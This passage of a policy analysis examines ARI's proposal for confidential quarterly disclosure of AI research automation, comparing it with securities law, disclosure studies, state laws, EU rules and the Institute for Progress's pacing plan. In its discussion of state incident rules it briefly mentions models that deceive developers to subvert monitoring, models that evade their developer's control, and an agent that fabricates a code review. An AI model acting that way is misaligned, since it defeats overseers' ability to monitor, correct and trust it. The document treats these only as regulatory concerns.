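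ARI does not define "material". In securities law, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important, a test the Supreme Court set in 1976 and courts still apply. Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft guide to corporate reporting, uses a broader definition, under which information is material if leaving it out, misstating it or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence the report's main users. The main user of ARI's filings is the regulator, so a change would be material if it could lead the regulator to open an examination, revise a standard or issue an emergency order. Developers would find that hard to predict, at least until the regulator had made some of those decisions, so numerical thresholds would be clearer at first.

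ARI's plan does improve on securities law in one respect, by covering companies whose shares the public cannot buy. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (2025), Strauss, O'Reilly and two colleagues at the Social Science Research Council, a US nonprofit, propose closing the same gap by reversing changes made in 2012 that let large private companies avoid public reporting. They would also add an AI-incident item to Form 8-K and a permanent section to Form 10-K on a company's AI strategy, governance, risks and dependencies. The SEC would explain which AI matters are material and act against AI washing.

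In *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2025) argue that the story of a runaway superintelligence has no place in corporate filings. They want companies to report material effects on the business instead of abstract capabilities. Unlike ARI's filings, these reports would be public and carry legal liability, but they would probably reveal little about research automation. ARI wants its filings to help settle whether the superintelligence story is plausible. A company could comply with both plans without much duplication.

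### How well do companies disclose AI risks to investors?

Two studies published in late 2026 checked whether companies disclosed real AI incidents in US securities filings. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, took 1,389 incidents from a public database, 307 of which involved a total of 21 US-listed companies. For each of these, they examined the company's 8-K, 10-Q and 10-K filings over the next twelve months and recorded the strongest disclosure: the incident itself, a legal consequence of it, general language about the same kind of technology or harm, or nothing related. The companies identified only four of the 307 incidents, or 1.3%, in these filings.

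The researchers designed the study carefully, registering it in advance and having a second coder independently check how they had matched incidents to companies. But the other 303 incidents can't all be counted as violations of the law. A chatbot's answer can harm a user without affecting the finances of a company the size of Alphabet, and in that case securities law doesn't require the company to report the harm.

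*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka et al., 2026) compared a larger sample of 1,901 incidents with the companies' filings before and after each one. In half of the cases, the company never disclosed even the general type of risk. The filings covered the relevant type for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Companies themselves reported 1.7% of the incidents, close to the 1.3% in the smaller study. This is only weak confirmation, because both studies drew on the same incident database. Both samples also leave out private companies such as OpenAI, which had more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

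Companies also rarely changed what they disclosed about a risk after something went wrong. In 845 cases, the company disclosed the type of risk both before and after the incident. It left the passage unchanged in 45% of these cases, and in another 44% it revised the text without adding anything about that risk. Language models did most of the classification for this study, though they agreed closely with a human coder on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages.

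British companies are similarly vague. In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) used a language model to classify every passage about AI in 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 UK-listed companies. The share of reports that named AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025, but only 4.3% of the 2025 reports contained "substantive" disclosure, which had to explain how the harm could come about and give concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. A remark that AI regulation might affect the company's compliance obligations counted only as "moderate".

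The 4.3% is probably somewhat too low. Jaworski and Sutton gave each report the rating that most of its AI-risk passages received, so a report with one excellent passage and three moderate ones counted as moderate. They also tested the model on 474 passages that were all from large companies and labeled by one person. But these problems are much too small to explain the gap between 41.2% and 4.3%. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in more than 30,000 US annual filings. The share that mentioned AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, but many of the disclosures were generic.

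### Would confidential filings be any better?

Companies' reports would probably be better where ARI asks for numbers. A company asked for its autonomous share of compute can't answer with a general statement about how fast AI is evolving. It also has to report the quarterly figures whether or not they are material to investors. Companies' low disclosure of harms to society is therefore weak evidence of how often they would omit these figures. It does support ARI's decision to create a separate program, since the dangers of automated research would mostly fall on people who own no shares in the company.

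The vagueness could easily return in the written parts, such as a description of how people supervise the agents. Jaworski and Sutton suggest that boards may lack the processes or data to be specific, or that companies may fear specific statements will expose them to lawsuits and upset investors. Confidentiality would reduce that fear but would not give a company data it doesn't have. For material-change filings, which depend on a company's own judgment, the poor record of incident reporting is more worrying.

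Secrecy also removes the pressure that publicity puts on companies. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. Those filings were public and included violations that government inspectors had found, so the example supports inspection and publicity more than confidential self-reporting.

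Researchers could do these studies only because anyone can download the filings, but nobody outside the government could test ARI's program in the same way. Under the blueprint, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would review each part of the plan before it expires after nine years. An earlier review, with access to both the filings and the underlying records, could find problems in time to fix them.

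### ARI's safeguards

Developers would have to keep the records behind their filings. If a filing warranted a closer look, the regulator could conduct a for-cause examination itself or hire an accredited independent verification organization to do it. Incident reports and whistleblowers could also prompt examinations. A developer would face penalties for knowingly making false statements or failing to keep the required records, but not for an error that it found and corrected in good faith. ARI says no developer would be penalized for a truthful disclosure alone.

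These safeguards have quite different effects on a company that under-reports, one that floods the regulator with detail, and one that honestly cannot measure its automation:

| Safeguard | Under-reports | Floods the regulator | Cannot measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained records | Examiners can recalculate the figures | More material to search | Little help if the logs never showed who was in charge |
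| For-cause examinations | Work only if something arouses suspicion | Can find what matters, but slowly | Can help to find a workable method |
| Accredited verifiers | Add examiners, once such organizations exist | Add readers | Add expertise, but have no agreed standard to apply |
| Whistleblower protection | Perhaps the best chance of detection | Little use without a violation to disclose | Little use |
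| Penalties for knowing falsehood | Deter lies, but not convenient definitions | No effect, because the details are true | No effect on honest estimates |
| Protection for corrected errors | Open to abuse just before an examination | May encourage a stream of small corrections | Useful once the company finds its mistake |
| No penalty for truthful disclosure alone | Removes one motive for hiding | Protects the flood | Protects an honest admission |

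### A company that under-reports

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer whose autonomous share of experiments jumped from 12% to 31%, keeps reporting 12% to avoid attention. Its filings would look more ordinary than those of an honest competitor whose figures vary. If examiners investigate only what looks unusual, they will tend to investigate the competitor.

Random audits would largely solve this problem. Suppose each filing had a one-in-four chance of an audit, and an audit always exposed a false figure. A company that filed eight false reports in a row would have about a 10% chance (0.75^8) of escaping detection. If five developers each filed four times a year, the government would need to do about five audits annually. Judging by the time METR spent at Anthropic, roughly three full-time staff could do them. ARI already wants a dedicated team, modeled on the Federal Reserve's permanent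 supervision of the largest banks, to examine each developer's safety practices. Congress could have that team audit the filings too.

Penalties would also have to be large enough. If a company gains G from a false filing and has a probability p of getting caught, the expected fine exceeds the gain only if the fine is more than

G / p

If a company stood to gain $50 million by misreporting and had a 10% chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $500 million to deter it. ARI does not suggest an amount.

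The word "knowingly" creates another weakness, because managers can avoid asking questions whose answers they don't want to know. Securities law is stricter because the SEC can bring a case over an inaccurate periodic report without proving that anyone intended to deceive. ARI's proposal would have each developer name an officer responsible for its safety framework, but it wouldn't require anyone to certify the quarterly figures. A signed certification, like the one on Form 10-Q, would make it harder for managers to plead ignorance. But it would not stop Larkfield from choosing a definition of "autonomous work" under which the share really is 2%, which only precise measurement rules could prevent.

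Larkfield might also correct a deliberate misstatement the week before examiners arrive, call it an error, and claim the protection for honest corrections. US tax law generally protects taxpayers who correct a return only if they do so before the tax authority contacts them about an examination. ARI's good-faith condition might also exclude Larkfield's correction, but a fixed cutoff would avoid arguments about motives.

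An employee who knows the true figure could report it without waiting for an audit. ARI would protect whistleblowers who disclose violations. It would also help to protect employees who report that a figure is misleading, even if it is lawful. ARI doesn't mention paying whistleblowers, though the SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases that rest on their information. A financial reward might matter to an employee who stands to lose shares worth millions. Whistleblowing will become less dependable as automation grows, because fewer people will see how the research is done.

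ARI's promise not to penalize truthful disclosure removes only part of a company's motive to hide information. Examiners' findings could still lead to stricter reporting duties, count against the company under its own safety framework, or result in tougher standards for everyone. The company may consider these outcomes worse than a fine.

Accredited verifiers could eventually share the work of checking with government examiners. ARI models their supervision on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to inspect the auditors of public companies. Developers would pay verifiers through a fund run by the regulator, no verifier could depend too heavily on one developer, and verifiers would have to rotate. These rules are meant to keep verifiers from going easy on the developers who pay them. But ARI acknowledges that no healthy market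 for such verifiers exists and that one may never emerge, so government examiners would have to do all the checking at first. AI research also has nothing comparable to the detailed accounting standards that financial auditors apply.

### A company that floods the regulator

A company can also hide an important fact among thousands of unimportant ones. If five developers each filed one material-change report a week, the regulator would receive 260 a year, along with 20 quarterly reports. A company might file too many reports to conceal something, but cautious lawyers could also bury an important fact without meaning to. ARI's rules wouldn't penalize a company for filing too much, but they might for filing too little.

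Securities regulators are familiar with disclosures that give investors little useful information. In its 1976 decision defining materiality, the Supreme Court warned that too low a standard could bury shareholders in trivial information. Allmendinger and colleagues describe research on the SEC's 2011 cybersecurity guidance. Before the guidance, companies that warned of cyber risks were more likely to suffer breaches later. Afterward, companies disclosed the risks regardless of their exposure, and the warnings became less useful for predicting breaches.

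A similar problem arose with the 2023 rule. Some companies used the new cyber item for incidents they had not found to be material, and in May 2024 a senior SEC official encouraged them to report such incidents under a different item. ARI's regulator could likewise keep optional reports separate from required ones. A standard form would help even more, with fields for the old share, the new share, the date of the change and a short explanation. The company could keep the remaining detail in its own records, where examiners could ask for it. The regulator would also need the power to reject filings that didn't follow the form, because ARI's safeguards deal almost entirely with false reports, not excessive ones.

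### A company that cannot measure

Some companies will fail to measure who is in charge of a job, even when they try in good faith, because it is hard to do. Suppose Larkfield's logs record that a person started each job but not whether an agent had chosen it. The company thinks the autonomous share is between 15% and 40%. Reporting 27%, roughly the midpoint, would make the estimate look far more certain than it is, but reporting nothing may break the filing rule.

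ARI would protect a developer that corrects an error, but Larkfield hasn't made an error yet. It knows its figure is uncertain but can't correct it. The promise about truthful disclosure should protect Larkfield if it reports the whole range and explains the uncertainty, but ARI doesn't say whether a range would satisfy the duty to file.

Under the cyber rule, a company that lacks some of the required information when its 8-K is due must say so, then amend the filing within four business days of obtaining it. ARI's proposal could similarly let developers report a range, along with the method they used and a date by which they expect to have a better estimate. The date is important because a company that would rather not know could also claim that it can't measure something. Examiners could help distinguish inability from unwillingness by checking whether the company measures the same thing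 for its own managers.

The penalty for missing records could fall on an honest company. ARI would penalize false statements only if they were made knowingly, but it doesn't apply that condition to a failure to retain records. A developer that lost logs through a software fault could therefore be penalized even if it reported the loss immediately. Strict liability has some logic, since a company could destroy records to defeat an examination, but the regulator would need some discretion over accidents. The regulator should also specify from the start which records companies must create. Otherwise a company that kept detailed logs would risk more than one that kept hardly any.

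### Spies and leaks

The government would hold the filings of every leading US developer in one place. A foreign intelligence service could use them to decide which company to target, and a competitor could learn which kinds of research were worth automating first.

To protect this information, ARI proposes the security controls and public-records exemptions already described, along with "appropriate and secure access" to a company's records for verifiers. The exemptions only block legal requests for the filings, so protection against spies depends entirely on the security controls, which ARI doesn't specify.

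The government might not be able to keep the reports secure. In 2016 hackers broke into EDGAR, the SEC's system for company filings, and stole financial results before publication. The SEC later charged nine defendants over trades that it said had made at least $4.1 million using the stolen information. Those results would soon have been public anyway, but most filings under ARI's proposal would stay secret, so a thief could benefit from them for longer.

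ARI's design limits the damage from a theft because the detailed records would stay with each developer, and the government would routinely receive only the filings. A thief who learned that agents now account for 31% of Larkfield's experiments would not learn how the agents work. The written explanations are more dangerous, particularly in a material-change filing, because they might describe the technique that caused the jump. This is another reason to prefer short, standard forms over long reports.

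The government could also keep the filings on a network with no internet connection and record everyone who opens them. Insiders would be harder to guard against, and some safeguards that make the filings more trustworthy would increase the risk from them. ARI wants verifiers and government examination teams to rotate so that they don't grow too close to the companies they check, but each rotation exposes a developer's research to more people. ARI's restrictions on moving between examiner and developer jobs would make these people less likely to take what they learn to a competitor. Examiners could also work on the developer's premises and take away only their conclusions, which would leave fewer copies to steal.

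## What must companies already tell the government, and who could adopt the new rules?

California, New York and Illinois require large AI developers to report on the dangers of models they use internally, normally every three months. California's and New York's statutes do not mention automating AI research, and Illinois largely copied them. A company could therefore hand most of its experiments to AI agents without telling any state what share they run. The federal government has only voluntary arrangements, which give officials access to models.

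Congress could fill this gap with a law. The executive branch and a financial regulator in New York could each fill part of it using powers they already have.

### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its strictest rules apply to developers above the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a safety framework that describes how it reviews risks before releasing a model or using one "extensively internally", and how it manages the danger that a model in internal use will get around oversight.

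Every three months, these developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a private summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. A developer can choose another "reasonable" schedule by notifying the office in writing. California's public records law does not apply to the summaries.

This resembles ARI's quarterly disclosure but covers a much narrower subject, catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its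 developer or user.

Larkfield, the invented company whose agents' share of the computing for its experiments rose from 12% to 31%, would have to mention the change only if it connected the change with such an incident in its assessment. Even then, the summary might contain no numbers. The duty also covers "any" assessment, so if Larkfield made no assessment in a quarter, it might have nothing to send.

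SB 53 makes a company's own promises enforceable. If a developer's framework includes a threshold for automated AI research, as Anthropic's does, ignoring that threshold breaks the law. But the company writes the threshold and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The fines are at most $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of this size, and only the state attorney general can sue. In the earlier example, the fine had to be more than $500 million to deter the developer from misreporting.

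Incident-reporting rules don't require developers to routinely disclose how they use AI to build new models either. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. One type of incident is relevant to automated research. It occurs when a model deceives its developer, outside a test, to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. A developer might not have to report an agent that made up a code review, and wouldn't have to report one that did a researcher's job well.

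The law's whistleblower rules are similarly narrow. They protect employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which would probably exclude the Larkfield analyst who compiled the compute figures. California's general whistleblower law would still apply to her, but she would need a violation to report, and no rule requires the figures.

Supporters of SB 53 acknowledge that it leaves work to do. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement the law, calls it a critical first step because it makes companies produce evidence that governments can check. The study lists a response to possible recursive self-improvement among California's remaining tasks.

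### New York and Illinois

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. It has the same compute and revenue thresholds, definition of catastrophic risk, and duty to summarize assessments of internal use as SB 53. Companies send the summaries to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator.

New York's office has somewhat more authority than California's. Developers need its agreement to use a different reporting schedule, and it may share their internal-use summaries with other government bodies. California's statute lets officials send incident reports and employee reports to the federal government but does not mention the summaries. A federal regulator might therefore have more success in New York if it wanted to see what companies had already told the states.

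The law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the March amendments removed the act's requirement for annual independent audits and its ban on deploying models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments also removed models made by distillation from the definition of a frontier model, so New York's law now has the same gap as ARI's compute threshold.

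New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California. New York can fine a company up to $3 million for a repeat violation.

Illinois's SB 315 has the same 72-hour deadline and also requires summaries of internal-use assessments about every three months, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The law requires frameworks that cover the risks of internal use, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Most of the law takes effect in January 2027, but the rules on frameworks and audits start a year later, Wilson Sonsini notes.

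Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, and it sets rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An auditor could check whether a company had kept a promise in its framework to limit or monitor automated research. But an audit of compliance with Illinois law would not normally produce a compute share, because the law does not require companies to calculate one.

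### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers more models than the state laws because its compute threshold is a tenth as high and regulators can designate smaller models. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that a model will reach it. The Commission therefore learns of large training runs early, but the notice doesn't cover whether people or AI systems are doing the research behind them.

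An accompanying code of practice describes how developers can comply. It includes the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that developers should consider when they look for systemic risks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, finds that Europe also covers a wider range of harms than any US state, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

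This comes closer to ARI's subject than anything in SB 53 or RAISE, but it still concerns what a particular model can do and how dangerous that is. A company might report that a new model is good at running experiments without reporting how many of the company's own experiments the model now runs. The Act's duties also center on models that a company puts on the European market, so it is less clear how far they extend to a model that only the company's staff use. The Commission can demand information to check compliance, and could ask about automation in a particular case, but that differs from receiving comparable figures regularly.

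### Voluntary federal testing

In May 2026, CAISI signed testing agreements with three developers, adding to those it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI. Under the newer agreements, it examines models' capabilities and their implications for national security before public release. In June, Executive Order 14409 created a voluntary framework through which companies can give the government early access to their models. The White House finalized a testing framework in August but had not published it by September.

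Government testers could use such access to learn how good an unreleased model is at AI research, but not how much AI research its developer has used it for.

In its May letter to the White House, Americans for Responsible Innovation urged a review of whole developers. The June order instead provides access to models, and companies can decline to take part.

The government's relationship with developers is not entirely voluntary, however. According to ARI's August blueprint, the administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models based on unspecified criteria. CSIS reports that on June 12 the government used an export control directive to block non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. These measures control who gets a model, but a company could comply with all of them without reporting its internal automation of research.

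### What ARI would add and what it would repeat

Larkfield's jump from 12% to 31% is a useful test of the existing arrangements:

| Arrangement | What officials receive | Would they learn of the jump? |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly summaries in three states | The company's assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Only if the company connected the jump with such a risk |
| State incident reports | Accounts of serious failures | Not if nothing went wrong |
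| Illinois audits, from 2028 | An independent check of compliance | Perhaps, if the company had promised to track automation |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Information about a model's capabilities and risks | Perhaps as background |
| CAISI agreements and the June order | Access to models | No, though tests might show that the new agent was capable of the work |
| ARI's disclosure program | Compute shares and review rates | Yes, if the measurement rules count the experiments that agents launch |

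The states' revenue test also means that a developer with no product would not have to give California or New York internal-use summaries, though it would still have to report critical safety incidents. ARI's test would cover such a developer because it is based on spending.

Other parts of ARI's plan overlap heavily with state law. Companies already write safety frameworks and report incidents, and California and Illinois already have special whistleblower protections. The disclosure program itself repeats very little of state law, but it would add four filings a year with different contents from the state ones. Quarterly schedules in three states mean up to 12 submissions a year, although a company could probably send nearly the same summary to all three.

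Some of the records would serve both purposes. A company that tracks which agents work without supervision can use that information both to assess risk and to calculate a compute share. The federal regulator could also compare the state summaries with the figures in federal filings. If a company told New York that its internal agents posed little danger because people checked everything, but reported a review-sampling rate of 0.1% in its federal filing, an examiner would have reason to ask about the discrepancy.

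### Bills in Congress

The most detailed bill is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. It would require frontier developers to disclose information about their models, obtain a form of third-party audit, and not retaliate against whistleblowers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* compares the draft's transparency rules to SB 53 and RAISE and adds that the draft would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI.

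If Congress copied the state rules closely, developers would still not have to include the autonomous share of compute in their federal summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use. Congress could add ARI's program to the disclosure section fairly easily, because the bill would already define which developers have to report. The larger CAISI budget could pay for people who understand the filings.

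The table of contents in the draft of *The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) lists voluntary reporting on AI adoption and use, next to provisions on employment data. That reporting could help economists track AI in ordinary workplaces, but it would be a poor substitute for ARI's rules because a laboratory with something to hide could choose not to report.

The House bill that ARI supports, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, is much narrower than ARI's own proposal and would leave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to set the disclosure rules. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026) gives examples of what developers would disclose, including a summary of the training data, how the model is trained, and whether the developer collects user data. "How the model is trained" could conceivably include AI's part in designing the training, but the examples suggest that the disclosures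 would be about the product.

Senators have worked on at least two approaches. Stan (2026), citing Reuters, reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a draft under negotiation in September would legally require AI companies to take reasonable precautions against harm (a "duty of care") and let the government block unsafe models. Ten days later, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* that another measure would have the FTC enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies.

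The filings ARI proposes would suit either approach. A regulator with the power to block models could use them to decide when to look closely, such as after a sharp rise in automation. An FTC disclosure law could require the filings, but the FTC mostly deals with competition and consumer protection and would need technical help to judge whether a job was autonomous. The three main bills before Congress in early December would instead create a new regulator in the Commerce Department.

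Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that in October the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee also announced a framework for catastrophic AI risks. The number of proposals shows that Congress is interested, but makes it harder to predict which bill could include ARI's program.

### Should federal law override state law?

The dispute over state laws could stop a bill even if most members of Congress agreed about disclosure. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and dropped it. That December, President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override burdensome ones.

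The Great American AI Act would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release. Transformer reports that people who work on AI safety disagreed about whether the bill was good enough.

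In the simple model of the feedback loop, with r = 1 and a doubling every six months, software would become 64 times as efficient in the three years before the states could act again. During that time, the quarterly summaries to California, New York and Illinois would probably stop. Congress could replace them with something better, but if the federal rules covered only public releases, federal and state governments together would know less about internal use than they do now.

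Companies have a reasonable argument for a single rule, particularly on measurement. If New York counted only the computing that runs the agents, and California also counted the experiments they launch, Larkfield would correctly report 2% to one state and 31% to the other. Fifty definitions would make the figures hard to compare and expensive to produce. ARI agrees that automation disclosures must be uniform, but wants to achieve this without a general ban on state laws.

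Under what Americans for Responsible Innovation calls "compliance equivalence", obeying the federal rule would satisfy a state rule only if the federal rule covered the same conduct and protected people at least as well. Other state laws would remain, and obeying the federal rule would give a company no immunity from lawsuits under them. Applied to existing duties, this might work as follows:

| State duty | Closest part of ARI's plan | Would obeying the federal rule be enough? |
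|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | A framework that meets federal minimum standards | Probably, where it covers the same risks |
| Report incidents within 72 hours | "Prompt" reports to the government | Only if the federal deadline were at least as short |
| Summarize catastrophic risk from internal use | Quarterly disclosure of research automation | Probably not, because the subject is different |
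| Hire an independent auditor each year | Examinations by the government | Unclear, because Illinois also regulates the published audit report |

Companies would therefore get less relief than they want. They might also argue with states over whether two rules cover "the same conduct", and ARI does not say who would settle such disputes. States could even require their own automation reports with a broader definition. That would preserve their freedom but somewhat reduce the uniformity ARI wants.

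ARI has opposed a weak federal substitute for some time, arguing in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that transparency alone is insufficient. The same argument applies to its own disclosure program if Congress adopts only that part. A regulator might then receive strong evidence that research was moving too fast for humans to oversee, but have no safety standard to enforce. The blueprint describes the program, the standards and the examinations as inseparable.

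In the September coalition letter, sent two days after Stan's article on the Senate draft, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and its co-signatories told senators not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. The draft's reported power to block unsafe models would meet part of their demand for enforceable standards, but the draft would also override state laws. A compromise would probably depend on how strong the federal rules were, which is also ARI's test for accepting preemption.

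### What the executive branch could do without a new law

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in October and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2017 to 2020, so he knows the forms that ARI used as a model for its filings. He was also in charge when the commission disclosed that company results had been stolen from its filing system.

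The task force could recommend ARI's program or ask companies to join a voluntary version. A task force cannot fine private companies on its own. To make reporting mandatory without Congress, the administration would have to find authority in an existing law.

The nearest precedent is the Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect information from companies about industries that matter to national defense. President Biden used it in October 2023 to order developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report on their training, security and safety tests. The Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports in September 2024 but never finalized the rule, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

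A new order could use the same method and add questions about the autonomous share of compute. The Act already restricts the release of confidential business information, which would suit ARI's design. But most of its powers expire unless Congress renews them, and the maximum fine for refusing to answer is $10,000, though prison is also possible. Companies could argue that Congress meant the Act for surveys of industrial capacity, not permanent supervision of research. The next president could also cancel the program, which is a serious weakness if the program is meant to build a long record.

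The government could instead put the reporting duty into its contracts, requiring any developer that wants to sell AI to federal agencies to disclose its research automation every quarter. One advantage over ARI's own penalties is the False Claims Act, under which a contractor can owe three times the government's losses if it knowingly makes a false claim for payment. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard. Employees who expose such a fraud can receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered.

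Contract rules have limits too. They wouldn't cover developers that don't sell to the government, and a company could stop selling to the government if it thought the filings revealed too much. The government would also have to show that the disclosure requirement was connected to what it was buying. Courts blocked the Biden administration's vaccination rule for contractors partly because they doubted that purchasing law allowed it. An agency that uses a model for sensitive work can reasonably ask who or what built it, but would find it harder to justify questions about research on unrelated products.

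Trump has spoken both for and against restrictions on AI. The Associated Press reported on September 14 that he had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". In early November, according to Reuters, he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On November 19, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". He could see confidential quarterly reports as a guardrail, but the examinations and fines that would make them reliable look more like the regulation he opposes.

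### New York could act first

New York's Department of Financial Services may write rules to implement the RAISE Act. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* quotes the statute as letting the department consider "additional reporting or publication requirements for information to facilitate safety and transparency". A requirement to report a quarterly figure for research automation would fit that description quite well. California's law gives its agency no comparable general power.

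New York could require something like ARI's filings without a new state or federal law. The act applies to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state, which probably includes every leading American developer. It also makes large developers pay the office's costs, so the state would not have to fund the work from its general budget.

The rule would carry some legal risk for the department. Companies could argue that the RAISE Act covers catastrophic risk and that a compute share is too loosely related to it. The department could answer that automation affects whether people can stop a model from evading control, which is one of the three dangers listed in the act. Federal lawyers might also challenge the rule, and the three-year ban in the House draft would probably end it. If Congress passed that ban without creating its own reporting program, ARI would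 lose the quickest way to get the information it wants.

### Who would accept the proposal?

DiMolfetta linked the October framework to Clayton's task force by subject and timing, which is not evidence that the task force supports the plan.

The companies' past conduct gives some idea of which rules they would accept. Anthropic already publishes figures on research automation, so having to report them would be less of a burden for it than for a competitor that has never collected them. It might even welcome a rule that made the others do the same. But publishing data from a week the company chose is much easier than reporting every quarter under a regulator's definitions and letting examiners recalculate the results.

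State politics also suggest that ARI's figures would be easier to require than its inspections, though the figures would be much less useful without inspections. CSIS found that the heaviest state proposals failed, while more modest ones, close to what companies already did, became law. California legislators added a third-party evaluation requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it. New York dropped its audit requirement after fierce opposition, but Illinois later passed one anyway.

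## What do critics and rival plans propose instead?

Under ARI's disclosure program, the government would learn how far a company had automated its research, but it couldn't use the program to slow that research. Some critics want governments to impose limits immediately. Others think broad new federal rules would do more harm than good. Several plans in between would let automation continue while the government prepared for possible problems.

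### The employees' letter

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They were asking for the ability to slow down, rather than for a slowdown itself. They argued that their employers were close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that being able to control the pace was a good way to deal with them.

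The signatories' views carry some weight because they work where the evidence is. But *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) says they gave no specific justification for any of these claims. This 23-point plan, published on August 6 by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that promotes innovation, is the most detailed response to the letter. It finds empirical support for rapid progress toward full automation, but says that how much this would speed up AI is less well understood. The case for serious risks, and for pacing as the answer, rests mostly on qualitative arguments.

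Fist and colleagues still favor some preparation, partly because they think that if the risks materialized and the government had no plan, public pressure could lead to crude measures such as a ban on new data centers.

### How "pacing" would work

The plan turns the employees' request into an if-then rule. The government would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing to other work. Some of these resources could go to spreading the benefits of existing AI, by serving customers or developing new applications, and the rest to making automated research safer, through work on the models or on society's defenses against them.

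CAISI would write the thresholds into guidelines. The Institute for Progress's examples include models improving faster than a set rate, an AI system finding an efficient way to break a major encryption system, and a series of incidents in which misbehaving models cause a set amount of harm. The guidelines would also cover how much human oversight automated research needs and how to move people and chips without ruining the company.

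The rule is fairly soft, because crossing a threshold would only "trigger consideration" of moving resources, and the plan does not specify the incentives. The institute also does not think that today's automation justifies using it.

A good argument for pacing is that a company would use the freed resources instead of leaving them idle. AI might still improve faster than it does now. But in the simple model of the feedback loop, moving resources once can delay a runaway without preventing it. Suppose a company moves a quarter of its research chips to other work, so that research takes a third longer. With r = 1, software efficiency doubles every 8 months instead of every 6. With r = 2, the runaway happens after about 27 months instead of 20.5. To stop the doublings from speeding up when r = 2, the company would have to move another 29% of its remaining research chips each time efficiency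 doubled.

The delay of almost seven months would also use up most of the US lead over China, which the Institute for Progress estimates at about eight months. The institute proposes lengthening the lead through tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and developing technology to verify an international agreement. For example, inspectors could rerun a small sample of a data center's work to check that a country had described it truthfully. By optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide work on this kind of technical verification.

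### Voluntary publication or compulsory reports?

The Institute for Progress wants companies to publish much more than ARI would require. This includes how they divide computing power between experiments designed by AI and by people, how often people review each type of task, how much better internal models are than public ones, and what is driving progress. However, it opposes requiring these disclosures by law. It wants Congress to require transparency only about risk management, incidents and the documents that describe how models should behave, and to protect whistleblowers.

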